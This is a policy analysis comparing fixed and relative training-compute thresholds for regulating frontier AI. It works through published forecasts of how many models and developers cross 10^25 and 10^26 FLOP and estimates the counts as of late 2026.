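EU law already has a relative definition alongside its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can therefore try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than those models. The definition doesn't specify how large the gap has to be. In year 3 of the invented example, five developers have passed 10^26 FLOP, so all five are also above the EU threshold. On a strict reading of Article 3(64), only A has the most advanced capabilities. If a tenth of A's compute is close enough, B and C do too. Each year more developers cross the fixed threshold, and as the leaders pull away, more of them have grounds to rebut the presumption. The final count therefore depends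 on how many developers try and how often the Commission agrees.

The AI Diffusion Framework instead used the best model that anyone could already download as its reference point. The rule exempted published weights, and also any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The effective threshold for closed models was therefore the higher of 10^26 operations and the compute used to train that published model. In January 2025 no model had passed 10^26, so the second exemption made no difference at first. If someone had later published a model trained with 4×10^26 operations, closed models trained with 2×10^26 or 3×10^26 would have immediately become exempt.

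The rule treated models built on open-weight models in much the same way. ArentFox Schiff explains that additional training brought such a model under control only if it took more than 2.5×10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The quarter would have been the higher figure once the leading open-weight model's training compute passed 10^26 operations.

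This design is reasonable for export controls, because guarding a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a model that is just as good. It would be a strange way to count holdouts, because the list of developers to worry about would shrink every time one of them published a large model. The Commerce Department's announcement of May 2025 started the process of rescinding the framework but left its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The department has since formally repealed it, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

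### When the leader's compute is secret

Setting a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run depends on knowing the size of that run, which leading companies often don't publish. Epoch AI had to infer the compute of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from its benchmark scores. Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-4.1 above 10^25 FLOP because the model performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. Any error in the leader's figure carries over to the threshold. If an estimate of 10^27 FLOP could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the threshold could belong anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27. Under a fixed threshold, a wrong estimate of the leader's compute doesn't affect whether other developers qualify.

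Governments could avoid relying on estimates by requiring every developer above a low fixed threshold to report its training compute confidentially, then using those reports to set the relative threshold. This would probably work within one country, but under a treaty, the developer with the largest training run may be outside the treaty and report to nobody. If that developer hid a record run, the relative threshold would be too low and cover too many developers. For negotiators, that is a safer mistake than missing developers, which would happen only if they overestimated the leader's compute.

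Some designs also need less information. A ranking needs only the order of the developers, though that can be uncertain near the cut-off. The Frontier Model Forum's definition requires only the performance of released models, which anyone with access can test.

### When the leader jumps ahead

One very large run can immediately free the leader's rivals from the rules. Suppose that in year 3 of the invented example, A completes a run ten times as large as its last, while the other developers complete no new runs. The table uses compute as a stand-in for performance in the one-year rule and gives all runs and thresholds in units of 10^25 FLOP.

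| Threshold | Line before | Developers before | Line after | Developers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| One tenth of the largest run | 19.2 | 3 | 192 | 1 |
| Best run of a year earlier | 48 | 3 | 48 | 3 |
| Top five developers | None | 5 | None | 5 |
| One tenth of the second-largest developer's run | 4.8 | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |

With a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, B and C no longer qualify, although their models are as capable as they were the day before. If the threshold decided who was bound by an international limit, a non-signatory could free most signatories from that limit by training one enormous model.

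The one-year rule delays the problem. B and C stay on the list for now, but after a year A's new run sets the threshold, and they drop off unless they have caught up. A threshold based on the second-largest developer wouldn't change when A jumps ahead, but it would make the list longer. A regulator could also limit how fast the threshold may rise, for example to a factor of three a year, or let duties continue for any model that was covered on release. The option from Anderljung and colleagues already protects against a sudden jump, since a record run doesn't move the threshold until testers have found the model safe.

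The objection is therefore serious for the simplest relative threshold but much less so for the others. However, every remedy makes the threshold respond more slowly to the leader, so if the followers are catching up, the count will grow faster than supporters hoped.

### When a developer can't know its status

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to tell before training whether the rules would apply. A relative threshold doesn't fully allow this, because it may move during a run. But a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date can only rise, because that record can't shrink. A developer whose planned run is below the threshold in January will still be below it in July, provided the regulator's figure was right and the developer keeps to its plan. A developer whose run is above it may waste some money preparing for duties that no longer apply when the model is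 finished.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds based on compute and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies than thresholds based on performance, even if less accurate. They mention one partial remedy, letting technically expert regulators grant exemptions quickly.

Small developers need certainty most, and a relative threshold can give it to them if it has a fixed floor. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting all models below about 10^26 FLOP, so that academics and small companies would never have to wonder whether they were covered. A combined rule could cover only models trained with more compute than both the floor and a tenth of the largest run. This would also keep the list of covered models short as the field grows.

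### When a model drops out but stays dangerous

The main objection to a relative threshold for AI is that a model doesn't become safer when somebody else trains a larger one. Supporters can reply that leaving the frontier category isn't meant to certify that a model is safe. A chemical on the Environmental Protection Agency's list may be poisonous, but regulators know what it does and can deal with it under other rules. Similarly, a frontier law could handle unfamiliar models while separate rules handle known dangers.

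This is a good reply where those separate rules exist. Anderljung and colleagues expected something similar, writing that once researchers have identified systems with dangerous abilities, it will be possible to recognize training runs likely to produce the same abilities, even when those runs fall short of the state of the art. They also proposed minimal requirements for publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below a compute threshold, because someone else could download such a model and train it further until it passed the threshold.

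Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own definition, since a model trained on specialized data might be dangerous in one field while scoring badly on general tests. They suggest separate thresholds for particular risks. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers instructed a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules. The system identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, but it would not have counted as frontier AI under any of the relative definitions above.

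An international agreement starts with no other rules to fall back on. If its only threshold moves with the leading models, a developer two years behind can publish a model that would have caused alarm two years earlier, without breaking the agreement or even being invited to join it. Negotiators who want a relative threshold would have to add a fixed one for each danger they already understand.

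## How the two published forecasts work and why their totals diverge

An agreement with both kinds of threshold would need two lists, and the list for the fixed threshold would grow much faster. Two detailed forecasts from the spring of 2025 estimate how much faster, although both count models rather than developers. Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but only 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. Epoch AI expects 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and 11 close to the largest run that year. Most of the difference between the long lists and the short ones follows from assuming that developers keep dividing their compute between large and small models in the same proportions.

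### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute available for AI and work down to individual models. They assume this total grows 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. The lower estimate comes from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027.

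Kumar and Manning set training's share of this compute at 40% at first and 30% later in the period. In the year the share drops, training compute grows about threefold instead of fourfold, since 4.1 × 30/40 is about 3.1.

The next input is the share of training compute that goes into the largest run, which the paper calls the largest model share. A value of about 16% roughly reproduces the paper's central results. The rest goes to smaller models, and the allocation gradient, k, describes how it is split. The fraction of training compute that goes to models smaller than x times the largest is x^k. When k is 1, models less than half the size of the largest get half the compute, and models less than a tenth of its size get a tenth.

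Suppose developers have 100 units of training compute in a year and the largest run takes 16. With k at 1, models smaller than 1.6 units use 10 units in total, which leaves 90 for models between 1.6 and 16. Small models are more common than large ones within that range, so the average size is about 6.25 units. Dividing 90 by 6.25 gives about 14 models within a factor of ten of the largest. The same calculation for lower ranges gives the number of models above any fixed compute threshold. Repeating it with different values for the uncertain inputs produces the intervals.

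| Kumar and Manning's forecast | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| New models each year within one OOM of the largest run, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | |

The 14 to 16 in the last row is the range over which the median moves during the four years, not a margin of error, and actual yearly counts vary far more. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, when the actual numbers of models within one OOM were 7, 19, 16 and 11. The average of 13 is close to the forecast, but a guess of 15 every year would have been off by 8, 4, 1 and 4. Four years is also a short period for judging whether a count is stable, especially when it more than doubled between the first year and the second.

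An early comparison is encouraging for the fixed-line forecast. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly halfway between the paper's median forecasts of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025.

### Epoch AI's six inputs

Epoch AI's forecast starts with the largest training run and works down to smaller ones. Three of its six inputs determine the largest run's size: the developer's hardware spending, the amount of computing each dollar buys and the length of the run. A leading cluster cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025, enough to buy about 83,000 Nvidia H100s at $36,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, the run uses about 2.9×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, used 4.6×10^26 FLOP.

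In the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster roughly triples every year, price-performance improves 1.3-fold and training runs get 13% longer. Multiplied together, these rates mean that training compute grows about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical 4.6-fold that the scenario is meant to continue.

The other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number close in size to the largest run, and how the sizes of the rest are distributed. A notable model is one that set a record, attracted many citations or users, cost a lot to train or has historical importance. Epoch AI expresses the sizes of notable models from 2010 to 2024 as fractions of the largest run, then adjusts this distribution so that a chosen number of models exceed a tenth of the largest. It draws each future year's models at random from the adjusted distribution and counts how many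 exceed a given threshold.

| Epoch AI's scenarios | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters they were already building in 2025 and then stop increasing their spending, and only one or two of them stay at that scale. Even so, 61 models pass 10^26 FLOP. Many models can therefore pass a fixed threshold in a highly concentrated industry that disappoints investors.

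The relative count is less certain than the fixed count. It is 19 times as large in the aggressive scenario as in the conservative one, while the fixed count is about nine times as large. Kumar and Manning describe the relative trend as more stable, which is true of how their median changes over time but doesn't make its level more certain.

The figure of 56 deserves little weight, though. Epoch AI got it by assuming that 18% of all notable models would be near the largest run, a percentage it chose mainly to agree with an earlier forecast by its own staff. The aggressive scenario also needs about 700 gigawatts of power for training in 2030, compared with about 50 in the median scenario, and Epoch AI expects AI data centers to have only around 100 gigawatts in total that year. Epoch AI had already halved the aggressive scenario's spending because an earlier version needed even more power,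 and it calls the revised version plausible but unlikely.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. With information up to 2022, its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five models across four high compute thresholds. With information up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. This accuracy is respectable for a total that may reach the hundreds, but an error of five would be almost half of a near-frontier count of 11. The test also extrapolated training compute directly, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts of spending and chip prices are accurate.

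The range from 61 to 528 isn't comparable to Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals, because Epoch AI calls its outer scenarios "plausible extremes" and attaches no probabilities to them. The confidence intervals it publishes within each scenario cover hardware, the length of training runs and the distribution of sizes, but not the three inputs that differ between scenarios.

### Why the same assumptions give a long list and a short one

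Kumar and Manning's two results come from the same imagined population of models. In the example with 100 units of training compute, models within one order of magnitude of the largest get 90 units in total, those in the next band down get 9, and those in the band below that get 0.9. Each band has a tenth of the compute of the band above, but each of its models also uses a tenth as much, so every band contains the same number of models.

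That number depends only on the largest run's share of training compute, written here as s. With k at 1, the number of models whose size is between x and x + dx, as a fraction of the largest, is dx/(s × x). Adding these up from 0.1 to 1 gives:

New models a year in each OOM = ln(10)/s, or about 2.3/s

A share of 15% gives about 15 models. If every OOM below the leader holds 15 new models a year, the number of new models above a fixed line T depends on how many OOMs fit between T and the largest run, M:

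New models a year above T ≈ 15 × log10(M/T)

This is a rough approximation, since the paper lets its inputs vary, but it shows why the count above the fixed threshold T accelerates. When the largest run grows fourfold in a year, it moves log10(4), or about 0.6 OOM, further above T. At 15 models per OOM, each year should therefore bring about nine more new models above T than the year before (0.6 × 15 = 9), while the number within one OOM of the largest run stays at 15.

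The paper's medians for 10^25 FLOP fit this well. The last three columns of the table apply the approximation to them.

| Year | Models above 10^25 at year's end (paper's median) | New that year | Implied largest run (FLOP) | New above 10^26 | Total above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | | | | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 2.9×10^26 | 7 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 1.4×10^27 | 17 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 4.6×10^27 | 25 | 49 |
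| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 1.6×10^28 | 33 | 82 |

The number of new models rises by 10, then 8, then 8, close to the predicted rise of about 9. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude above 10^25, so 15 fewer new models should pass it each year. That gives a total of 82 by the end of 2028, almost the same as the paper's median of 81. The implied sizes of the largest training run are also reasonable, within a factor of two of the estimates for Grok 4 in 2025 (about 5×10^26 FLOP) and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 (nearly 10^27 FLOP).

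An increase of about nine a year is much slower than exponential growth. Kumar and Manning describe the fixed counts as growing "superlinearly, but subexponentially" in the workshop version of their paper. The list above 10^25 FLOP nearly doubles in 2025 but grows by only 41% in 2028, even though the compute behind it keeps multiplying. A regulator that planned for the list to double every year would hire far too many staff.

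Comparing the headline figures also overstates the gap between the two definitions. The 165 includes every model that has ever exceeded 10^25 FLOP, whereas the 14 to 16 covers a single year's releases. In 2028 alone, 48 new models exceed 10^25 FLOP and about 15 come within one OOM of the leader, so the fixed threshold covers about three times as many. A running list of models that currently meet the relative threshold would be somewhat longer than 15, because some of the previous year's models would still qualify. If the leader's compute has grown by 0.6 OOM, models within 0.4 OOM of the previous year's leader still qualify, which adds about six. The fairest comparison for the end of 2028 is therefore 165 models with about 21.

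### Eleven models near the leader or fifteen

Both studies use a band of one order of magnitude, but Epoch AI's figure of 11 models is for 2030, and Kumar and Manning's forecast ends in 2028. Epoch AI expects its near-frontier count to grow 11% a year, so working backwards from 2030 gives about 6.5 models in 2025 and 9 in 2028. For the years both forecasts cover, Kumar and Manning expect roughly twice as many.

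One reason for the difference is that Epoch AI fitted its trend to data since 2010, a period in which the median year had only three models near the largest run. Many of those years came before large language models, when a single experiment could be far larger than any other. Kumar and Manning's figure is closer to the 2020 to 2023 average of 13, which is probably the better guide to an industry where several rich companies are building the same kind of product.

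Epoch AI also counts only notable models whose training compute it can estimate, which in 2023 meant 44 of 70 notable base models. It expects these omissions to affect mainly smaller models, since the largest are nearly always notable and well documented. But leading developers now publish fewer details, and the near-frontier count could miss a large model if its training compute is undisclosed. Epoch AI also doesn't count further-trained versions of a model separately, which lowers the count. It notes that EU guidelines can treat a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

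The difference can also be expressed through the largest run's share of the year's training compute, s. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all the year's training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so s is 20%. The formula 2.3/s then gives 11.5 models near the leader, close to Epoch AI's 11. The match is partly luck, because the models in Epoch AI's scenario do not follow the k = 1 distribution. Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models correspond to total training compute of about 6.5 times the largest run. Kumar and Manning assume a share and calculate how many models are near the leader, while Epoch AI assumes how many are near the leader, which determines the share.

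Epoch AI forecasts fewer models near the frontier than Kumar and Manning do, but more above the fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It expects about 80 models above that threshold by the start of 2028, a number that Kumar and Manning's forecast reaches at the end of that year. The gap is wider by the start of 2030, when Epoch AI forecasts 235 models and extending the approximation of Kumar and Manning's forecast by a year gives about 124.

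Faster growth in the largest run explains some of this, but the main reason is that Epoch AI puts more models well below the leader. In 2030, its median scenario has 162 notable models, 11 of them in the top order of magnitude (OOM). If each lower OOM also held 11, the other 151 would span almost 14 OOMs, but GPT-1 and GPT-6 Astra are only about eight apart. The lower OOMs must therefore hold more models than the top one, which means a k below 1 in Kumar and Manning's terms. At a k of 0.9, each OOM holds about 26% more models than the one above it, and Epoch AI's distribution must be weighted even more toward smaller models.

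The predicted number of models above a fixed threshold depends less on the frontier over time. When Epoch AI varied its inputs one at a time, the number of models near the largest run strongly affected the early forecasts for 10^26 FLOP but had little effect by 2030, when a run of that size is average. The shape of the distribution lower down continues to matter, and using the distribution from one unusual past year instead of another can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two.

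### The assumption behind the flat line

The formula 2.3/s does not include a growth rate. However much total compute grows, the number of models within one OOM of the leader will not change as long as the largest run takes the same share, s, and developers divide the rest in the same way. The count in the invented example of six developers is also flat because its inputs are constant. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 models a year therefore depends mostly on the value assumed for s. A share of 5% would give 46 models a year, and a share of 50% would give between four and five.

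Kumar and Manning examine some of this uncertainty by drawing the share from a uniform distribution instead of their usual one. The medians for the end of 2028 then fall from 165 to 137 for 10^25 FLOP and from 81 to 68 for 10^26. The uniform distribution changes how likely they consider each share to be. A share that rises every year would be a bigger problem for the forecast, which assumes that the share stays constant over time.

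Kumar and Manning take one of their growth rates from Dean, who expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow only 2.25-fold a year. The rest comes from the leading company's share of that stock, which grows 1.5-fold a year, from about 5% in 2024 to about 20% in 2027. Kumar and Manning use the 3.4 figure to help estimate growth in total compute. This fits awkwardly with their forecast, which holds concentration steady, because the figure already includes rising concentration.

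More recent estimates support this. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled, so its share of the world's operational AI compute rose to 10% to 15% by the end of the year. Epoch AI warns that this is too little evidence for a stable trend, but it expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to keep growing faster than the industry's in 2026.

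Suppose the largest run's share follows the same path, starting at 15% in 2025 and rising by a third each year while the run grows fourfold.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run's share of training compute | 15% | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| New models within one OOM of the largest run | 15 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| New models above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 23 | 23 | 21 |

The relative count falls by more than half. The fixed count still rises to about 110 by the end of 2028, but by roughly the same number of models each year, so its acceleration also depends on holding the share steady. The only result that holds in both cases is that the fixed list keeps getting longer. If the share instead fell by a quarter each year, the relative count would rise from 15 to about 36.

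A company's share of the world's chips does not directly determine the share of the largest run, though. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception to OpenAI's usual pattern of increasing training compute roughly a hundredfold with each numbered generation. A company can gain chips and use them for experiments or to serve customers, leaving its largest run, and the threshold based on it, unchanged.

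Several leaders can also grow together. Dean projects that at the end of 2027, OpenAI will use 20% of the world's AI compute, Google's frontier AI work 16%, xAI and a unified Chinese effort 12% each, Anthropic 11% and Meta's frontier AI work 6%. Compute would become much more concentrated, mostly because smaller users' shares would shrink, but all six would still have more than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. If their largest runs were in the same proportion, a relative threshold of one tenth would cover all six. The number of models near the frontier could fall without reducing the number of parties to the negotiations, if companies stopped releasing several large models a year.

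The assumption about how much compute goes to training is weaker than the one about concentration, but it matters less. Dean's 40% is an estimate of what OpenAI spent on all its training runs in 2024, including attempts at future models. The final runs behind released models take much less. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put them at 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Those percentages exclude the compute used to serve customers, which took up about half of OpenAI's total in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They also measure spending, and because final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do, the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

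If the true training share were 10% instead of 40% throughout, and nothing else changed, every run in Kumar and Manning's forecast would be a quarter of the size. The fixed count would reach each level about a year later than forecast. The relative count would stay the same, because the leader's run would shrink by the same factor as every other run.

Epoch AI also notes that its forecast does not include the effect of regulation on how many models developers build, so its totals describe what would happen without an international limit.

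## How many developers have crossed each line so far

Epoch AI's table of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, lists 33 models from twelve developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, the 77 models that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2026 would come from roughly 28 developers. The dates on which developers crossed the line suggest a much lower number.

### From 33 models to twelve developers

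Sorting the 33 models by release date gives these counts:

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Grok-3's release, February 2025 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 | 4 | 22 | 24 | 33 |
| Developers above 10^25 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Developers above 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Developers within one OOM of the largest run | At least 3 | At least 12 | 2 | 5 |

In 2024, 18 new models passed 10^25, and eight developers crossed that line for the first time. In the first half of 2025, 11 more models passed it, but Huawei was the only new developer. If new developers kept appearing at that slower rate, the 44 further models needed to reach 77 would add four developers, for a total of 16 instead of 28. Half a year is little evidence, but a slowdown makes sense because companies that have already crossed the line keep releasing models.

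Twelve is a minimum. Epoch AI reviewed seven companies exhaustively because it knew they had enough hardware, but it looked for lesser-known developers mainly through test leaderboards and download counts, so it could easily have missed one that published neither scores nor weights. It also found 22 models that it thinks were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they reached that level. One of them is Kling, a video generator from Kuaishou, a Chinese company that isn't among the twelve.

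The relative count was much less steady. At the end of 2024, the largest run with a listed estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0×10^25. A tenth of that is 5×10^24, so all eleven developers qualified, as did Alibaba, whose Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9×10^24. Then xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, which raised the line ninefold in a day and left only xAI and Google above it. OpenAI crossed it again ten days later with GPT-4.5, and Meta and Anthropic followed in April and May. A treaty using this definition would have gone from at least twelve parties to two and then five within five months, while the count above 10^25 rose by one.

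A recheck confirms the mid-2025 count of five, but narrowly. Google's 5.0×10^25 is only 9% above the line. Meta is included because of Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2×10^25, which was still in training when Epoch AI compiled the table. Without it, Meta's largest run is 3.8×10^25 and the count is four. The two developers above 10^26 are xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is included because of a speculative figure of 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI thought could be anywhere from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26.

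Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate. Four are from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora) and four are from Google (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3). They can't change the number of developers above 10^25, because both companies qualify through other models. But if one model from each company used more than 10^26, the number of developers above that line would rise from two to four.

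### How outsiders estimate training compute

Training compute is fairly simple to estimate when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's table.

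Another method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their quoted speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the run. Epoch AI used it for GPT-4. If only the cost is known, dividing it by the price of renting chips gives a rougher estimate. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch AI converted into a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP.

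For models with no such details, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores. For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute that matched the score of the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median across tests. Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute the same way. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

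Errors of that size can put a developer on the wrong side of a line. In the check, the method estimated 1.5×10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, almost twice the true figure, which would have wrongly placed Alibaba above 10^25. It estimated 2.0×10^25 for a Llama 3 model when the true figure was 6.3×10^24. Five of the seven estimates were too high. If a company has unusually efficient training methods, its models score better for the same compute, so the curve overestimates how much compute it used.

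The next table shows how much this could change the mid-2025 counts. It leaves Epoch AI's high-precision estimates unchanged and shifts all the others by a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI measured that error only for estimates from test scores, so applying it to the other rough figures is a simplification.

| Line | Developers as listed | If rough estimates are too high | If rough estimates are too low |
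|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 12 | 10 | 12 or more |
| 10^26 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| One tenth of Grok-3's run | 5 | 3 | 7 |

These are outer limits, because real errors wouldn't all run in the same direction. The count above 10^25 is the most secure because most of the twelve developers have at least one well-documented model above the line. The relative count is also sensitive to errors in the leader's figure. In a later table comparing American and Chinese models, Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 3.5×10^26 instead of 4.6×10^26. With everything else unchanged, that revision adds Z.ai to the mid-2025 count, raising it from five to six. It would have raised the count on the day of Grok 3's release from two to six.

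OpenAI had probably crossed the 10^26 FLOP line by February 2025, although the mid-2025 table puts it below. The table's figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4×10^25 FLOP, is based on the model's test scores. The later table gives GPT-5 a slightly higher figure, 6.6×10^25, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5. The same article puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and says GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 FLOP, so a similar budget would have taken GPT-4.5 well past 10^26. Even the article's other illustrative figure, $200 million for pre-training, implies about 2×10^26 FLOP at the same cost per FLOP. The mid-2025 count should therefore probably be three, if Anthropic's estimate is right.

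Estimating training compute from test scores no longer works well for new models. Reasoning models do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without more training compute, so Epoch AI didn't apply the method to them. Epoch AI also didn't use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because training methods had improved since the models used to fit the curves were released.

### The largest run in 2026

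The best candidate for the largest known run is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, at a site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the hardware as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell NVL72. The article's text calls them 100,000 server racks, but its headline and a quote from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, refer to GPUs. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so reading the figure as racks would make the estimate 72 times too high.

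A GPU of this type has a quoted speed of about 2.5×10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them do about 8.6×10^24 operations a day, so the New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 implies a run of a little under four months. A 60-day run would come to about 5×10^26. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips do twice as fast, a 120-day run would reach about 2×10^27. Reasonable assumptions therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of four, and a relative line set at a tenth of the estimate would vary by the same factor.

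Somebody else may have done a larger run without announcing it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. A single run using all that compute would be 1.5×10^27 FLOP. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to have more than twice Fairwater Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026. A fair range for the largest run of 2026 seems to be 5×10^26 to 3×10^27 FLOP, with 10^27 as the best single guess.

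That guess implies that the record has grown slowly, reaching only about twice Grok-3's level 18 months later, or roughly 1.6-fold growth a year. Measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, growth is about threefold a year. Epoch AI's fivefold rate describes the trend among top-five models since 2020, so the record itself can grow more slowly for a while. This makes the relative line easier to meet than the usual trend suggests. At threefold growth, a developer could be 2.1 years behind the leader and still be within a factor of ten, compared with 1.4 years at fivefold growth.

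### The count in late 2026

Published estimates become scarce after mid-2025. The later Epoch AI table has no figure for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2. It also has none for Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI had earlier estimated at 1.5×10^26. If the count includes only current estimates, Anthropic drops off the list of developers above 10^26 only because its estimate is missing. The next table combines the mid-2025 figures with the few newer ones.

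| Developer | Country | Largest published estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^26 by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Nearly 10^27 (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | US | 5.0×10^26 (Grok 4) | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | 1.5×10^26 (Claude Opus 4, no longer listed) | Very likely |
| Meta | US | 5.2×10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, unfinished) | Possibly |
| Google | US | 5.0×10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Very likely |
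| Z.ai | China | 3.6×10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | No sign of it |
| ByteDance | China | 2.5×10^25 (Doubao-pro) | No sign of it |
| Mistral | France | 2.1×10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | No sign of it |
| NVIDIA | US | 1.8×10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) | No sign of it |
| Alibaba | China | 1.5×10^25 (Qwen3-Max) | No sign of it |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1.1×10^25 (Metabrain) | No sign of it |
| Huawei | China | 1.1×10^25 (Pangu Ultra) | No sign of it |
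| Inflection | US | 1.0×10^25 (Inflection-2) | No |

Thirteen developers have a published training compute estimate of at least 10^25 FLOP: seven American, four Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Moonshot, another Chinese company, is probably the fourteenth. Its Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Models of this type use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. Kimi K2, the previous generation, used about 3%. If K3 is similar, it uses about 90 billion parameters per token and would pass 10^25 FLOP after training on 18 or 19 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used for K2. DeepSeek, whose V4 model has a little over half as many parameters as K3, may also have crossed the line.

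Only OpenAI and xAI have a current published estimate of training compute above 10^26 operations. Google and Anthropic have almost certainly crossed that line too. Each had the computing power of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to do 10^26 operations in about three days. Google's largest published estimate is for a model from 2023, which reflects its secrecy more than the size of its recent training runs. Meta had nearly as much hardware, so four developers is a reasonable central guess and five a reasonable upper one. All five are American. A tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is also nearly 10^26 operations, so the same four or five developers meet the relative definition in late 2026.

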